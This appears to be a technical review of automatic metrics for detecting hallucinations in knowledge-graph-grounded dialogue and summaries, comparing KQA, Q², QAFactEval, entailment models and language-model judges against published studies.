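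A stricter fix is to let the model read the history but mark only words in the reply. This would fail some correct replies, because people often confirm a fact without repeating the name. In one conversation that mentioned Tony Gilroy, the user asked, in effect, whether Gilroy also wrote *The Bourne Legacy*, and SURGE's reply began "Yes, he did." If the reply had ended there, it would have answered the question, but a metric limited to the reply would have failed it because the film titles would have appeared only in the history.

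KQA as it stands has the opposite problem with this exchange, since the model can mark exactly the same titles when the reply is "No, he didn't". KQA can also miss negation within the reply itself. "She isn't married to Ashton Kutcher" contains the accepted answer to the question about Mila Kunis, and the comparison uses only the name. The model would probably mark his name despite the negation, because it also failed to abstain on the artificial passages from Sheikhi and colleagues.

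To test for this, researchers could take the reference replies, which score 93.30 on exact match, and negate the sentence that contains the answer. A good metric would give the negated replies a score close to 0. Their KQA score would probably stay near 93, because they still contain the same names. A language model could write the negated versions, and a person could check a sample.

A reply can also pass falsely when it is about the wrong subject but contains only one name of the right type. Park and colleagues print an example that comes very close. A user asks who stars in *Moneyball*, and SURGE replies, "Capote stars Seymour Hoffman and Ben Stiller. It's a romantic comedy." The reply gives the wrong film, a false cast member and the wrong genre. But Philip Seymour Hoffman was also in *Moneyball*, and the graph lists him there. If the model marks "Seymour Hoffman", both words are right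 and only "Philip" is missing, so exact match is 0 but token F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.67 ÷ 1.67, or 0.80.

Question-answering models from this period often failed to detect mismatches like this one, where the question is about *Moneyball* and the answer is about *Capote*. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) gave a larger version of BERT a passage about the Spanish renaming Fort Caroline as San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, the model answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. It gave the same answer with 99% probability when asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed to.

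Welbl and colleagues swapped names in the questions for others of the same type and searched for a change that made the model more confident in its original answer. With one swap and a small search, this worked for 70% of the questions when the model was trained on the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer, and for 34% when it was trained on SQuAD 2.0, which adds more than 43,000 unanswerable questions. Swapping ordinary words such as verbs worked more often, succeeding for over 60% of questions on SQuAD 2.0 even with a small search. But when they inspected 100 successful changes of each kind, only 51% of the word swaps had produced a sensible question that needed a different answer, compared with 84% of the name swaps.

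These rates overstate how often an ordinary mismatch would fool the model, because the search tries many changes and keeps the worst. KQA also changes the reply and keeps the question fixed, whereas Welbl and colleagues did the reverse. But the underlying fault is the same, and KQA uses a smaller BERT model. Its published recipe includes no unanswerable questions, so it is more like the 70% case. KQA's questions also contain less information. In "Rob Marshall directed by", only one word distinguishes directing from writing.

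The matching control keeps the accepted name in a reference reply and changes the subject or the relation. "Brad Pitt starred in Capote" should fail the question about *Moneyball*, and "Frank Beddor directed it" should fail the question about who wrote the book. The share of these replies that still passes estimates the false-pass rate for this type of error. If it is high, adding such replies to the training data as unanswerable examples may help. Welbl and colleagues trained their models on altered questions, which made them much less vulnerable without lowering their scores on ordinary questions.

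### Which hallucinations KQA should catch

KQA should do much better when a reply gives a wrong name as the answer. Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, divide the hallucinations of graph-based systems into eight types, mostly by where the wrong name comes from and how much it resembles the right one. In their running example, a user asks who directed *The Dark Knight* and what else he directed outside the Batman series. The correct reply names Christopher Nolan, *Insomnia* and *Inception*.

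The "soft" types use a name similar or closely related to the right one, and the "hard" types use a dissimilar one. A "grouped" hallucination gives a name of a related type, such as a company in place of a person, and a "repetitive" one reuses a name from the conversation. The two history-corrupted types result from false names in earlier turns. As before, the wrong name comes from outside the subgraph in extrinsic types and from within it in intrinsic types.

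Das and colleagues measured how common each type is in replies from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on OpenDialKG. They collected 200 replies for each of four ways of choosing the next word. The table gives their figures for greedy search, and its last column gives the result that KQA's definition implies for the question "The Dark Knight directed by".

| Type | Given as the director | Share of replies | KQA |
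| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extrinsic-soft | Steven Spielberg | 10.91% | Should catch |
| Extrinsic-hard | Joe Biden | 3.45% | Should catch |
| Extrinsic-grouped | Warner Bros. | 1.12% | Should catch |
| Intrinsic-soft | *The Dark Knight Rises* | 1.20% | Should catch |
| Intrinsic-hard | United States of America | 0.20% | Should catch |
| Intrinsic-repetitive | *Batman Begins* | 0.20% | Should catch |
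| History-corrupted, extrinsic | Warner Bros., after false names in the history | 3.30% | Catches some |
| History-corrupted, intrinsic | *The Dark Knight*, after false names in the history | 0.70% | Catches some |
| Any type, in another claim | Nolan, but with *Jaws* as one of his other films | Not measured | Should miss |
| Wrong relation | Nolan, but as the star of the film | Not measured | Should miss |
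| Head and tail reversed | "The Dark Knight directed Christopher Nolan" | Not measured | Should miss |

Whether KQA catches an error therefore depends more on where the error is than on its type. Das and colleagues built each example by replacing the director, which is what KQA's question is about. A reply that correctly names Nolan and then credits him with *Jaws* makes the same kind of mistake but still scores 1.

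KQA tests only some history-corrupted hallucinations, because it joins each generated reply to the dataset's history, which people wrote. It can catch a wrong answer that follows from a human mistake, but it never tests replies that follow a chatbot's own earlier mistakes, as happens in real use. A mistake copied from the history can also pass. SURGE described *Wicked* as a play, repeating an error from an earlier turn, but a question about the year wouldn't reveal it.

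Extrinsic-soft hallucinations make up about half of the 21.08% total under greedy decoding. They are also the hardest type for the hallucination classifiers that Das and colleagues trained. The best classifier had an F1 of 74.80 on them and at least 87 on every other type. KQA has an advantage here because exact match marks "Steven Spielberg" as wrong, just as it does "Joe Biden", even though Spielberg is more like Nolan. Token F1 is less strict and would give 0.5 to a reply that named Nolan's brother Jonathan.

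The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because Das and colleagues rejected 21% of the annotators' work for poor quality, and the rarest types make up less than one reply in 200. But the large gap between extrinsic-soft and the other types appeared with all four ways of choosing words.

The FADE dataset, made by automatically swapping names in OpenDialKG's human replies, would allow a direct test of KQA. For an extrinsic-soft example, a search engine finds a name of the same type whose facts resemble those of the original, and the name is used only if it appears in neither the conversation nor the one-hop subgraph. For the intrinsic types, the new name comes from the subgraph. The base data has 77,430 turns, and each type has between about 8,500 and 23,000 altered turns. One ready-made mixture is half unaltered, with the other half split equally among the eight types.

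Das and colleagues didn't run KQA on FADE, but the test would be simple. Researchers would separate the altered replies where the swapped name was the answer to KQA's question from those where it was in another claim. KQA's score should fall to nearly 0 in the first group and stay near 93 in the second. The relative size of the groups would show what share of wrong names KQA could catch. FADE couldn't test for wrong relations or negation, because it changes only names.

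### Errors in the graph

If the graph contains an error, a reply can pass KQA by repeating it. This isn't a fault if the aim is to measure faithfulness to the graph. But Kang and colleagues write that KQA measures whether replies contain "factually correct knowledge", and some of the facts in their examples are false.

A reply can repeat a false statement from the knowledge graph and still get 1 from KQA. One user asks for books by Richard Maxwell, and the gold knowledge for the reply is that he wrote *A Tale of Two Cities*, which is by Charles Dickens. Other facts about Maxwell in the graph describe a theatre director who founded the New York City Players. A literary scholar also called Richard Maxwell edited a modern edition of the novel, so the graph has probably listed an editor as the author and then merged him with the director. The graph also lists Tony Tanner, a critic who wrote introductions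 to Jane Austen's novels, as a writer of her *Sense and Sensibility* and *Mansfield Park*.

The two release years for *Wicked* probably have the same cause. Armentrout's novel came out in 2014, and 2008 may belong to another book with the same title. SURGE's reply gives Armentrout as the author and 2008 as the year, so it probably combines facts about two different books. Accepting every answer candidate makes sense when an actor has been in several films, but a book has only one first release year. For relations like this, researchers could flag any head with more than one tail and check it by hand.

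A graph can also split one thing into several entries. Among the facts that SURGE retrieved for the *Moby Dick* conversation, Melville is the writer of "Moby Dick; The Whale", while Norman Corwin and Ray Bradbury are the writers of "Moby Dick". The second entry probably includes film or radio adaptations. If a reference reply mentions Bradbury, KQA's question starts from the second entry, and a system that names Melville fails unless the graph also lists him there. The three printed facts don't show whether it does.

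Missing facts cause false failures more often than splits do, or at least more predictably. Freebase, the source of OpenDialKG's graph, closed in 2016. Rob Marshall directed *Mary Poppins Returns* in 2018, so a system that recommends it to someone who likes his films gives a true and useful answer but scores 0. The problem grows every year, and it affects newer language models most because their training data includes more recent facts.

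The high score of the human replies doesn't show that such failures are rare, because each question starts from a fact that is in both the reference reply and the graph. When a human mentions a film that the graph lacks, KQA has no question about it, so the omission doesn't lower the human score, though it can lower the score of a generated reply. To estimate the real rate, someone would have to check whether the marked answers in a sample of failed replies are true.

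KQA's questions may also be unreliable. *Learning Knowledge Bases with Parameters for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2020) describes an attempt to turn OpenDialKG dialogues into graph queries. The annotated facts were incomplete in most dialogues, so the researchers matched names in the text to the graph instead, much as KQA does. When they checked the results by hand, the templates were "noisy and incomplete", and most of the new dialogues generated from them contained imprecise knowledge. They used the matches for a different purpose and gave no error rate, but their results are a good reason to inspect KQA's questions before relying on them.

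### How bad are question sets made from graphs?

The researchers behind *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* inspected over 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 datasets used to test systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph. On average, they judged only 57% to be correct. The figures they list for the individual datasets average slightly less, about 56%, and vary enormously:

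| Dataset | Pairs checked | Judged correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FreebaseQA | 60 | 98.67% |
| CFQ | 60 | 71.67% |
| WebQSP | 100 | 52.00% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 300 | 49.33% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30.00% |
| MetaQA (films) | 60 | 20.00% |

With 60 pairs, the margin of error is up to about 13 percentage points in either direction, so the order of datasets with similar scores means little. But MetaQA does poorly even at the top of its margin of error. WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions are the two most widely used datasets in the field.

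The 43% figure can't be assumed to hold for KQA's questions, because OpenDialKG was not among the 16 and some of the faults come from how people wrote or labelled the questions. For example, WebQSP lists "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis. KQA is unlikely to make that mistake, because it takes the relation and the answer from the same triplet. The researchers also counted vague and subjective questions as faults, such as one about what to do in Atlanta with children, and no triplet would produce those.

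Other faults in question-answering datasets also occur in KQA. WebQSP still lists Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, though he left office in 2016, and OpenDialKG's graph similarly lacks recent films. The only accepted answer to one Dynamic-KGQA question is Lindsay Lohan, although other actresses fit equally well, as happens in KQA when the graph has an incomplete list. The poster for *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* also cites a question about George Wilson's job whose answer is "American football player", although several athletes and a character in *The Great Gatsby* share that name. A KQA question about Richard Maxwell or Tony Tanner is ambiguous in the same way.

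FreebaseQA has the best score in the table and is almost free of errors, but GPT-4o answered 90.39% of its questions correctly without access to a graph. A dataset can therefore have sound answers and still be a poor test of whether a system uses the facts it receives.

One person could audit KQA quickly with a sample of 100 questions. They would check that each reference reply states the fact and look for wrong or missing names among the answer candidates. This would estimate the error rate to within about 10 percentage points.

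### What KQA was built to do

Much of this criticism concerns a job that KQA was not meant to do. Kang and colleagues wanted a better test than BLEU or ROUGE of whether a reply contains appropriate knowledge, and KQA is one. Its single question has the practical advantage of asking about a fact that a person chose to mention at that point in the conversation, whereas a metric that checked every claim could give full marks to a reply full of true but irrelevant facts. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that automatic metrics are imperfect compared with human judges, and report three simpler scores alongside KQA.

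The defence works better for comparing systems than for describing them. If two systems add false remarks at about the same rate, KQA can show which one gives the needed fact more often. The defence fails when one system gives longer replies than the other. Suppose system A answers in one sentence and is right 50% of the time, while system B is right 55% of the time but adds two invented details to every reply. KQA ranks B higher. Training a system to maximize KQA would make this worse, since KQA doesn't penalize extra claims unless they keep the model from finding the right name.

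Both papers also draw stronger conclusions than the metric supports. Kang and colleagues take high KQA scores to mean that the replies "are formed with the correct facts", and Park and colleagues take DialogGSR's lead as a sign that it generates "more factually correct responses". Their scores are evidence only that the replies more often contain an accepted name. Testing whether the rest of each reply is true requires measuring precision, either with questions written from the reply, which can copy its errors, or by checking each claim.

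## What goes wrong when questions are written from a faulty reply?

Suppose a system says, "Frank Beddor wrote The Looking Glass Wars in 1951." The author is right, but the year is wrong. A metric that writes its questions from the reply might check the author with the question "Who wrote The Looking Glass Wars in 1951?" Because nobody wrote it that year, a careful question-answering model finds no answer in the graph, and the metric marks the author as wrong too. The year in the question is an inherited error, a false detail carried into a question from the text it was based on.

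Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, measured how often this happens in news summaries. They tested QAFactEval and the precision half of QuestEval, the two best metrics of this kind at the time. Earlier work had shown that both metrics could judge whether a summary contained an error, so they tested whether the metrics could also locate the error. Location matters for repairing a text, because a method like NPH, which replaces suspect names in a reply, does harm if it replaces correct ones.

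### Locating the false words

The study used two datasets in which people had labelled every word of machine-written summaries as supported or not. CLIFF covers one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and longer summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with 150 of each in the test set. GD21 adds 46 BBC summaries. In the summary-level test, a metric had to classify each summary as free of errors or not. The span-level test did the same for each name and noun phrase, and counted a span as false if any word in it was false.

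Kamoi and colleagues compared the metrics with two baselines. Exact match accepts a noun, name, number, adjective or pronoun in a summary if it appears anywhere in the article. DAE (dependency-arc entailment) is a trained model that checks each grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its object.

For whole summaries, the question-based metrics beat both baselines on GD21, roughly matched them on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, and did worse on CLIFF's BBC summaries. For spans, exact match beat both metrics on all three sets. The table gives F1 for finding false spans, counting only spans that both metrics checked, which favors the metrics.

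| Method | GD21 | CLIFF, CNN and Daily Mail | CLIFF, BBC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Flagging every span (estimate) | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

The last row is the calculated F1 of a method that flags every span as an error. Its precision is the share of all spans that are false, b, and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2b ÷ (1 + b). The values of b are 9.9%, 1.9% and 28.1%. QuestEval was barely better at locating errors than this method.

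The word labels in CLIFF are not very reliable. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, cite an agreement of only 0.35 between CLIFF's annotators. When they rechecked 74 of the dataset's BBC summaries, they found seven that CLIFF had wrongly marked as fully supported. Noisy labels probably lower every score in the table, but they don't easily explain why such a simple baseline wins.

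In graph-based dialogue, a counterpart to exact match is to check whether each name in a reply occurs in the subgraph. Most hallucinations in this setting are extrinsic, so this check should catch many of them. Any metric meant to locate errors in such replies should at least outperform it.

### How a true detail fails

One summary in the study reads, "For the past 15 years, I have been collecting matchbox labels." The article supports the matchbox labels but not the 15 years. To check "matchbox labels", the metric generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" Nothing in the article fits that description, so the correct response is "no answer", and "matchbox labels" fails the check even though the article supports it.

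A better question generator wouldn't prevent this. It could avoid a clumsy question such as "What have they collected?", which changes who did the collecting. But it couldn't identify "15 years" as false, because that is what the metric is for.

Inherited errors were very common. These are the shares of questions that contained one, among summaries with at least one false span:

| Metric and type of error | GD21 | CLIFF, CNN and Daily Mail | CLIFF, BBC |
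| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QAFactEval, extrinsic | 39.1% | 11.1% | 93.1% |
| QAFactEval, intrinsic only | 48.9% | 34.2% | 6.0% |
| QuestEval, extrinsic | 19.2% | 9.1% | 44.8% |
| QuestEval, intrinsic only | 25.7% | 17.3% | 3.6% |

QAFactEval's questions are 40% to 60% longer than QuestEval's, so they copy more of the summary.

The effect on true spans is less consistent. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval accepted 92.8% of true spans when the question had no inherited error and 65.4% when it had an extrinsic one. On CLIFF's BBC summaries, QuestEval's rate fell from 56.0% to 30.5%. But QAFactEval's rate fell only from 65.4% to 63.8% on the same BBC summaries, where almost every question about a false summary inherits an error.

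Kamoi and colleagues call inherited errors a major reason for the poor results, and the first two comparisons support that claim. On GD21, something else also seems to matter, because QAFactEval accepted only 29.3% of true spans even when the question had no inherited error. The cutoff may be responsible, since the researchers chose it to give the best F1 on validation data. If a metric barely separates true spans from false ones, flagging most spans comes close to the best F1 available.

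The two groups of questions are also not fully comparable, because the group without inherited errors includes all the questions from completely correct summaries, which may be easier to check. A cleaner test would be to ask about the same span twice, once with the false detail in the question and once without it, as in "What have I been collecting?"

### When copying an error helps

Inherited errors do little harm to a verdict on a whole text. They occur only if the text already contains something false, so a true detail that wrongly fails the check still moves the verdict in the right direction.

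Copying a false word into the question can be the only way to catch it. In the coffee example, Q² caught the false word "very" because its question, "What is very acidic?", copied it. The shorter question "What is acidic?" would have got the answer "coffee", and the reply would have passed. Copying a false adjective helps the metric detect the error, but also makes it mark the noun as the error.

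This does distort scores meant to show how bad a text is. In the Beddor example, the question about the year would fail because the year is wrong, and the question about the author would fail because it mentions the wrong year. The reply would score 0 on these two questions, the same as a reply that gets both facts wrong. If one system makes one mistake per reply and another invents whole replies, their scores can be closer together than they should be.

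### Longer and shorter questions

Shorter questions copy fewer errors, but they often have several right answers. In an example from Kamoi and colleagues, a summary correctly places flash flooding in Cambridgeshire but says it came in the early hours of Friday, which the article doesn't support. A short question about the place could leave out the time, but it could have more than one right answer because the article also mentions bad weather in two other counties.

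| Question about the true detail "Cambridgeshire" | Answer from the article | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where was there heavy rain? | Norfolk and Lincolnshire | Wrongly fails |
| Where has heavy rain caused flash flooding? | Cambridgeshire | Passes |
| Where has heavy rain caused flash flooding in the early hours of Friday? | No answer | Wrongly fails |

Only the middle question works, and choosing it requires knowing in advance which details are false.

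To test whether better-written questions would help, the researchers wrote 2,186 questions themselves for 150 CLIFF summaries. For each span, they wrote the shortest question that a reader of the summary could answer without ambiguity, and the longest, which often included almost the whole sentence. They usually added some of medium length. They ran QAFactEval with these questions in place of its own. None of the three lengths located errors better than the automatic questions. As expected, the longer questions contained more errors from the summaries.

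Results improved significantly only when the researchers chose each span's question after scoring, taking the highest-scoring question for a true span and the lowest-scoring one for a false span. They conclude that most spans have a question of the right length. This is weak evidence, because the selection uses the correct labels and would improve results even if the scores were random. The question writers could also see QAFactEval's questions and often based their longest ones on them, so the two sets were not fully independent. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that clearer wording alone would solve the problem.

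Cattan and colleagues split a text into question-answer pairs that each express a single relation, then judge whether the source supports each pair. One summary in their paper describes a man "who died of measles", but the source article doesn't establish the cause of death. Q² generates the question "Who died of measles?", which fails even though the man did die. Cattan and colleagues' method produces one pair about who died, which passes, and another about how he died, which fails. The whole summary scored 1 out of 5 with Q²'s questions and 7 out of 12 with the single-relation pairs.

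To test the scores, people rated which summary in each of 37 pairs was more consistent with its article. Differences in the single-relation score had a correlation of 0.73 with these ratings when humans judged each question-answer pair, and 0.54 when GPT-4o did. For Q²-style questions, the correlation was only 0.2. On 16 pairs of biographies, the Q²-style questions did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.71 when humans judged the answers, but 16 pairs are too few to show which method is better.

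### Details that no question checks

About 26% of the false words in the summaries that Kamoi and colleagues studied were outside names and noun phrases, so neither metric could flag them. Roughly 30% of these were prepositions and 24% were verbs. In a summary about a flooded theme park in Derbyshire, for example, annotators marked "have caused" and "forcing" as unsupported.

Dialogue systems make similar errors when they give a person the wrong role, as in SURGE's claim that Rob Marshall "wrote" *Memoirs of a Geisha*. No question has "wrote" as its answer, so a metric can catch the error only if a question copies the verb ("Who wrote Memoirs of a Geisha?") and the question-answering model doesn't answer "Rob Marshall", whom the graph lists only as the director.

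Some names also go unchecked because both metrics have a round-trip filter like Q²'s. The filter removed about 30% of the names and noun phrases in QAFactEval and under 5% in QuestEval, which writes several questions per span. Kamoi and colleagues counted the unchecked spans as true because the metric had found no error in them. Losing one span matters more in a chatbot's reply, which may contain only two spans.

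### Small talk and pronouns

Dialogue causes problems that rarely arise with news summaries. In an example from *Q²*, a dialogue system replied, "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." The first sentence is an opinion that needs no source, and the second agrees with the source. Q² still generated the question "What is purple?" and compared the answer from the reply, "my favorite color", with a different answer from the source.

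Q²'s filter for personal statements missed this question because "my" is in the answer. The reply had two valid questions, so if this one scored 0 and the other scored 1, the average would be 0.5. That counts as inconsistent under the researchers' cutoff, so a faithful reply would fail because the system mentioned its favorite color. Applying the filter to answers too would catch this case, but not opinions without a pronoun, such as "purple is lovely".

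Unresolved pronouns cause a different failure and help explain why about a fifth of random replies had no valid question. In early experiments, replacing pronouns with the names they refer to reduced that share. On the labelled replies, using a smaller question generator raised the share with no valid question by two to five percentage points.

Pronouns cause more trouble when the source is a graph. Q²'s source is usually a short passage about one subject, but a subgraph can contain dozens of books. If the reply is "Yes Frank Beddor wrote it", the question "Who wrote it?" could match any author in the subgraph. Replacing "it" with the title solves this if the software picks the right book, but a wrong title gives the question an error that wasn't in the reply.

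### Do the summary findings apply to dialogue?

Kamoi and colleagues leave this question open. They expect their findings to hold in other languages, but warn that summaries of other material, such as dialogue and stories, may contain different kinds of errors. Chatbot replies differ even more from the summaries in their study.

Their figures suggest that sentence length matters. Counting both types of error, 88% to 99% of the questions QAFactEval generated from one-sentence BBC summaries inherited an error, compared with 45% for the longer CNN and Daily Mail summaries. A question usually draws on one sentence, so it doesn't inherit errors from the others. Questions generated from a reply made of short, separate sentences should therefore inherit fewer errors than those from a BBC summary. For example, a question about the "stimulating effects" in the second sentence of the coffee reply need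 not copy "very" from the first.

The check is more likely to go wrong when a reply lists several facts in one sentence, because a question about one fact may assume another. If a system says that Adam Brown was in *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey* and *King Kong*, a question about the first film might be "Which film was Adam Brown in besides King Kong?" The graph doesn't support the assumption that he was in *King Kong*, so a strict model would give no answer and the correct film would fail the check.

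Direct tests of Q² on dialogue have had mixed results. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared Q² scores with human labels using the area under the precision-recall curve. They give a random baseline of 0.50 for this measure.

| Labelled replies | Q² |
| --- | --- |
| BEGIN, Topical-Chat | 0.76 |
| BEGIN, CMU | 0.73 |
| BEGIN, *Wizard of Wikipedia* | 0.56 |
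| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.54 |

The two higher scores come from sets in which one label is much more common than the other, and Kulkarni and colleagues warn that this can make weak metrics look successful. Q² was close to chance on HaluEval, which is the most relevant result here because the dialogues come from OpenDialKG and the replies from ChatGPT, a much stronger system than those in the original Q² study.

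Inherited errors can't fully explain that. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a trained classifier that uses no questions, and dialogue was also its hardest HaluEval task, with an F1 of 0.82 against 0.96 for summaries. The paper's explanation is that replies are shorter, leave more unstated and share fewer words with their source. Separating the causes would require word-level labels on dialogue replies and a count of how many questions copy a false word.

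### Stronger question writers

Language models now write much more fluent questions than the generators in QAFactEval. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write yes/no questions from summaries and answer them from both the summary and the article. At first the model tended to write only questions whose answer was "Yes", so Gilhuly and Shahzad had it write an answer key with the questions.

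They also used the key to check the evaluator, by measuring how often its answers from the summary matched the key. This helps find garbled questions, but it can't reveal inherited errors, because the key and the answers both come from the same faulty summary. Yes/no questions at least ask about a false detail directly. The article-based answer to "Have I been collecting matchbox labels for 15 years?" is "Unknown", which correctly flags the sentence but doesn't identify which part is wrong.

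If the question-answering model ignores the false year and answers "Frank Beddor" to the question about 1951, the true author passes, but a model that overlooks such details would also miss "very acidic". *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites several studies in which language models struggled to identify and refute false assumptions in questions. As models get better at this, checks that use questions written from replies should detect more faulty replies, but also fail more of the true details in them.

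Writing the questions from the source removes the problem. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) does this for machine translation. Llama-3 70B writes questions from the English original, then answers them twice, once from the original and once from the translation after another system has translated it back into English. The average F1 between the two answers was 0.815 for translations with spelling errors and 0.496 for those with altered meaning. The method in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025) also writes questions from the source or a reference translation, and it often beat existing metrics on literary texts.

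However, Ki and colleagues found that their metric had difficulty with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". The "very" in the coffee reply is the same kind of error.

### Questions from the graph

KQA's question "The Looking Glass Wars written by" contains nothing from the generated reply, so the reply's wrong year, 1951, can't affect it. KQA correctly accepts Frank Beddor as the author. But it checks the year only if the human writer also mentioned a release year, and an error in the graph can still produce a bad question.

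One way to check more of the reply is to turn it into triplets and look each one up in the graph. Each fact then gets its own verdict, but these verdicts can be poor at locating an error. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested their own earlier system of this kind on 295 medical statements that each contained one planted error. The system was second of five at detecting hallucinations on other datasets, but the triplet it ranked as most suspicious overlapped the error only 39.3% of the time, against 36.0% for a random triplet. For 41% of the errors, no extracted triplet contained any of the false words. Splitting the statements into clauses and checking each one with an entailment model did much better, at 62.0% against 41.7% for a random clause.

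A metric for graph-based dialogue could avoid extraction by asking a question for every relation the graph lists for an entity, such as the author, year and genre of *The Looking Glass Wars*. The reply about Beddor would pass on the author and fail on the year. A short reply would not answer most of these questions, so the metric would need a question-answering model that can abstain, and KQA's can't. The metric would also miss any claim that has no matching relation in the graph.

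## How do these metrics compare with entailment models and language-model judges?

In a 2022 comparison, question-based metrics and entailment models were about equally accurate overall, though the question-based metrics were slightly more accurate on dialogue. Language models now do much of this checking. They catch most wrong names and relations, but in a 2026 test two current models missed nearly every unsupported addition. The few studies that compare asking questions with asking for a direct verdict don't show that asking questions is more accurate.

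### Four other ways to check a reply

Suppose a user asks about *The Looking Glass Wars*, and a system replies, "Frank Beddor wrote it in 1951. I love that book." The graph lists Beddor as the author and 2004 as the year. KQA gives this reply the highest score because its question is only about the author. This table shows what the other designs should return if their models make no mistakes.

| Method | Result |
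| --- | --- |
| KQA | 1, for "Frank Beddor" |
| Entailment of the whole reply | A low probability that the graph's facts entail the reply |
| Splitting into claims | Author right, year wrong, opinion set aside |
| Triplet matching | (*The Looking Glass Wars*, written by, Frank Beddor) is in the graph, (*The Looking Glass Wars*, release year, 1951) is not |
| Language-model verdict | "Hallucination", with a reason that mentions the year |

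Whole-reply entailment uses the source as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis, and scores the reply by the model's probability of entailment. It covers verbs and negation, so it can reject "Rob Marshall wrote Memoirs of a Geisha" and "She isn't married to Ashton Kutcher", which KQA would probably accept. It also needs only one pass through one model. But the score doesn't show which part of the reply caused a low score, and "I love that book" can lower it as much as a wrong year, because no fact in the graph entails an opinion.

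Claim splitting locates the error in a reply. A language model rewrites the reply as short statements, such as "The Looking Glass Wars came out in 1951", and checks each one. When rewriting, the model has to replace "it" with the right title. The method takes one model call for the splitting and usually one more per claim.

Triplet matching checks a reply with a simple lookup, which leaves no room for lenient judgment. Extracting the triplets is the hard part, because software has to map "wrote", "penned" and "is the author of" to the right one of the graph's 1,358 relations and link every name to the right entry. Extraction can also drop the false words, as it often did in *MedHal-Loc*. If a triplet isn't in the graph, the reply may be wrong or the graph may be incomplete.

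Prompting a language model for a verdict is the simplest design to set up. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) includes the prompt it used for a Claude judge on FaithDial. The judge receives the knowledge passage, the dialogue history, the reply and the reference reply. The prompt allows paraphrases and small talk, and defines a hallucination as a fact found in neither the passage nor the history, so a capable model should handle both the opinion and the pronoun in the example. However, showing the reference reply could lead the judge to reject a faithful reply that uses a different fact. The prompt also counts broken or repetitive text as hallucination, so the hallucination rate doesn't measure faithfulness alone.

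### The TRUE benchmark

*TRUE* (2022) compared 12 metrics on 11 datasets with human labels: five of news summaries, three of dialogue, two of fact-checking claims and one of paraphrases. The researchers converted each dataset's labels so that every text was marked either consistent or inconsistent with its source.

They measured each metric by ROC AUC, the area under a curve that plots how many inconsistent texts a metric catches against how many consistent ones it wrongly flags. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one:

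AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

where s⁺ is the score of the consistent text and s⁻ that of the inconsistent one. Multiplied by 100, guessing gives 50 and a perfect metric 100. The measure needs no cutoff, so it avoids the arbitrary 0.5 in the original Q² tests, but anyone who uses the metric to filter replies still has to choose one.

The two main entailment metrics were SummaC and an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on the Adversarial NLI (ANLI) dataset. SummaC splits the source and the text into sentences, scores each sentence of the text by the source sentence that best supports it, and averages the scores. Q² also used 11-billion-parameter models for all its steps, so it was much larger than the original version.

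| Dataset | Q² | ANLI model | SummaC | QuestEval | Word overlap (F1) | Q², ANLI model and SummaC averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 79.7 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 86.2 |
| Q² (dialogue) | 80.9 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 72.2 | 65.9 | 82.8 |
| DialFact (dialogue) | 86.1 | 77.7 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 72.3 | 90.4 |
| Mean of nine datasets | 80.7 | 81.5 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 63.8 | 86.0 |

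The mean leaves out the two fact-checking datasets, because SummaC's model had trained on data from them.

Q² was significantly better than the next-best metric on its own dataset and on DialFact. DialFact is better evidence, because the first result may partly reflect that the same people built the metric and wrote the labels. DialFact has 8,689 conversational claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and *DialFact* (2021) had found that fact-checking models trained on other kinds of text did poorly on them. The ANLI model likewise scored 93.2 on FEVER, a dataset of ordinary written claims, but 77.7 on DialFact, while Q² fell only from 88.4 to 86.1.

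One reason may be that Q² discards questions about personal statements. In one example from *TRUE*, a reply correctly describes a medical finding about cognitive behavioral therapy and adds "so I'm going to try that for now". Both entailment metrics wrongly marked it as inconsistent, probably because of the last clause.

The ranking is reversed on BEGIN, and plain word overlap beats all three leading metrics. The version of BEGIN in *TRUE* has only 836 sentences, and it counts vague replies such as "I don't know about that" as inconsistent. Word overlap can easily detect these replies because they share few words with any source.

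Averaging the three leading metrics raised the mean to 86.0, so they must often fail on different texts. Some errors still got past all three. For example, they all accepted a reply that called "philately" "actually a french word coined by george herpin", when according to the source it is the English version of a French word coined by Georges Herpin. Nearly every detail in the reply matches the source.

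Errors in the human labels also limit the scores. The researchers reread 80 texts that all three metrics had misjudged and found that the human label was wrong for 35 of them. In a random sample of 100 texts, the label was wrong for 10.

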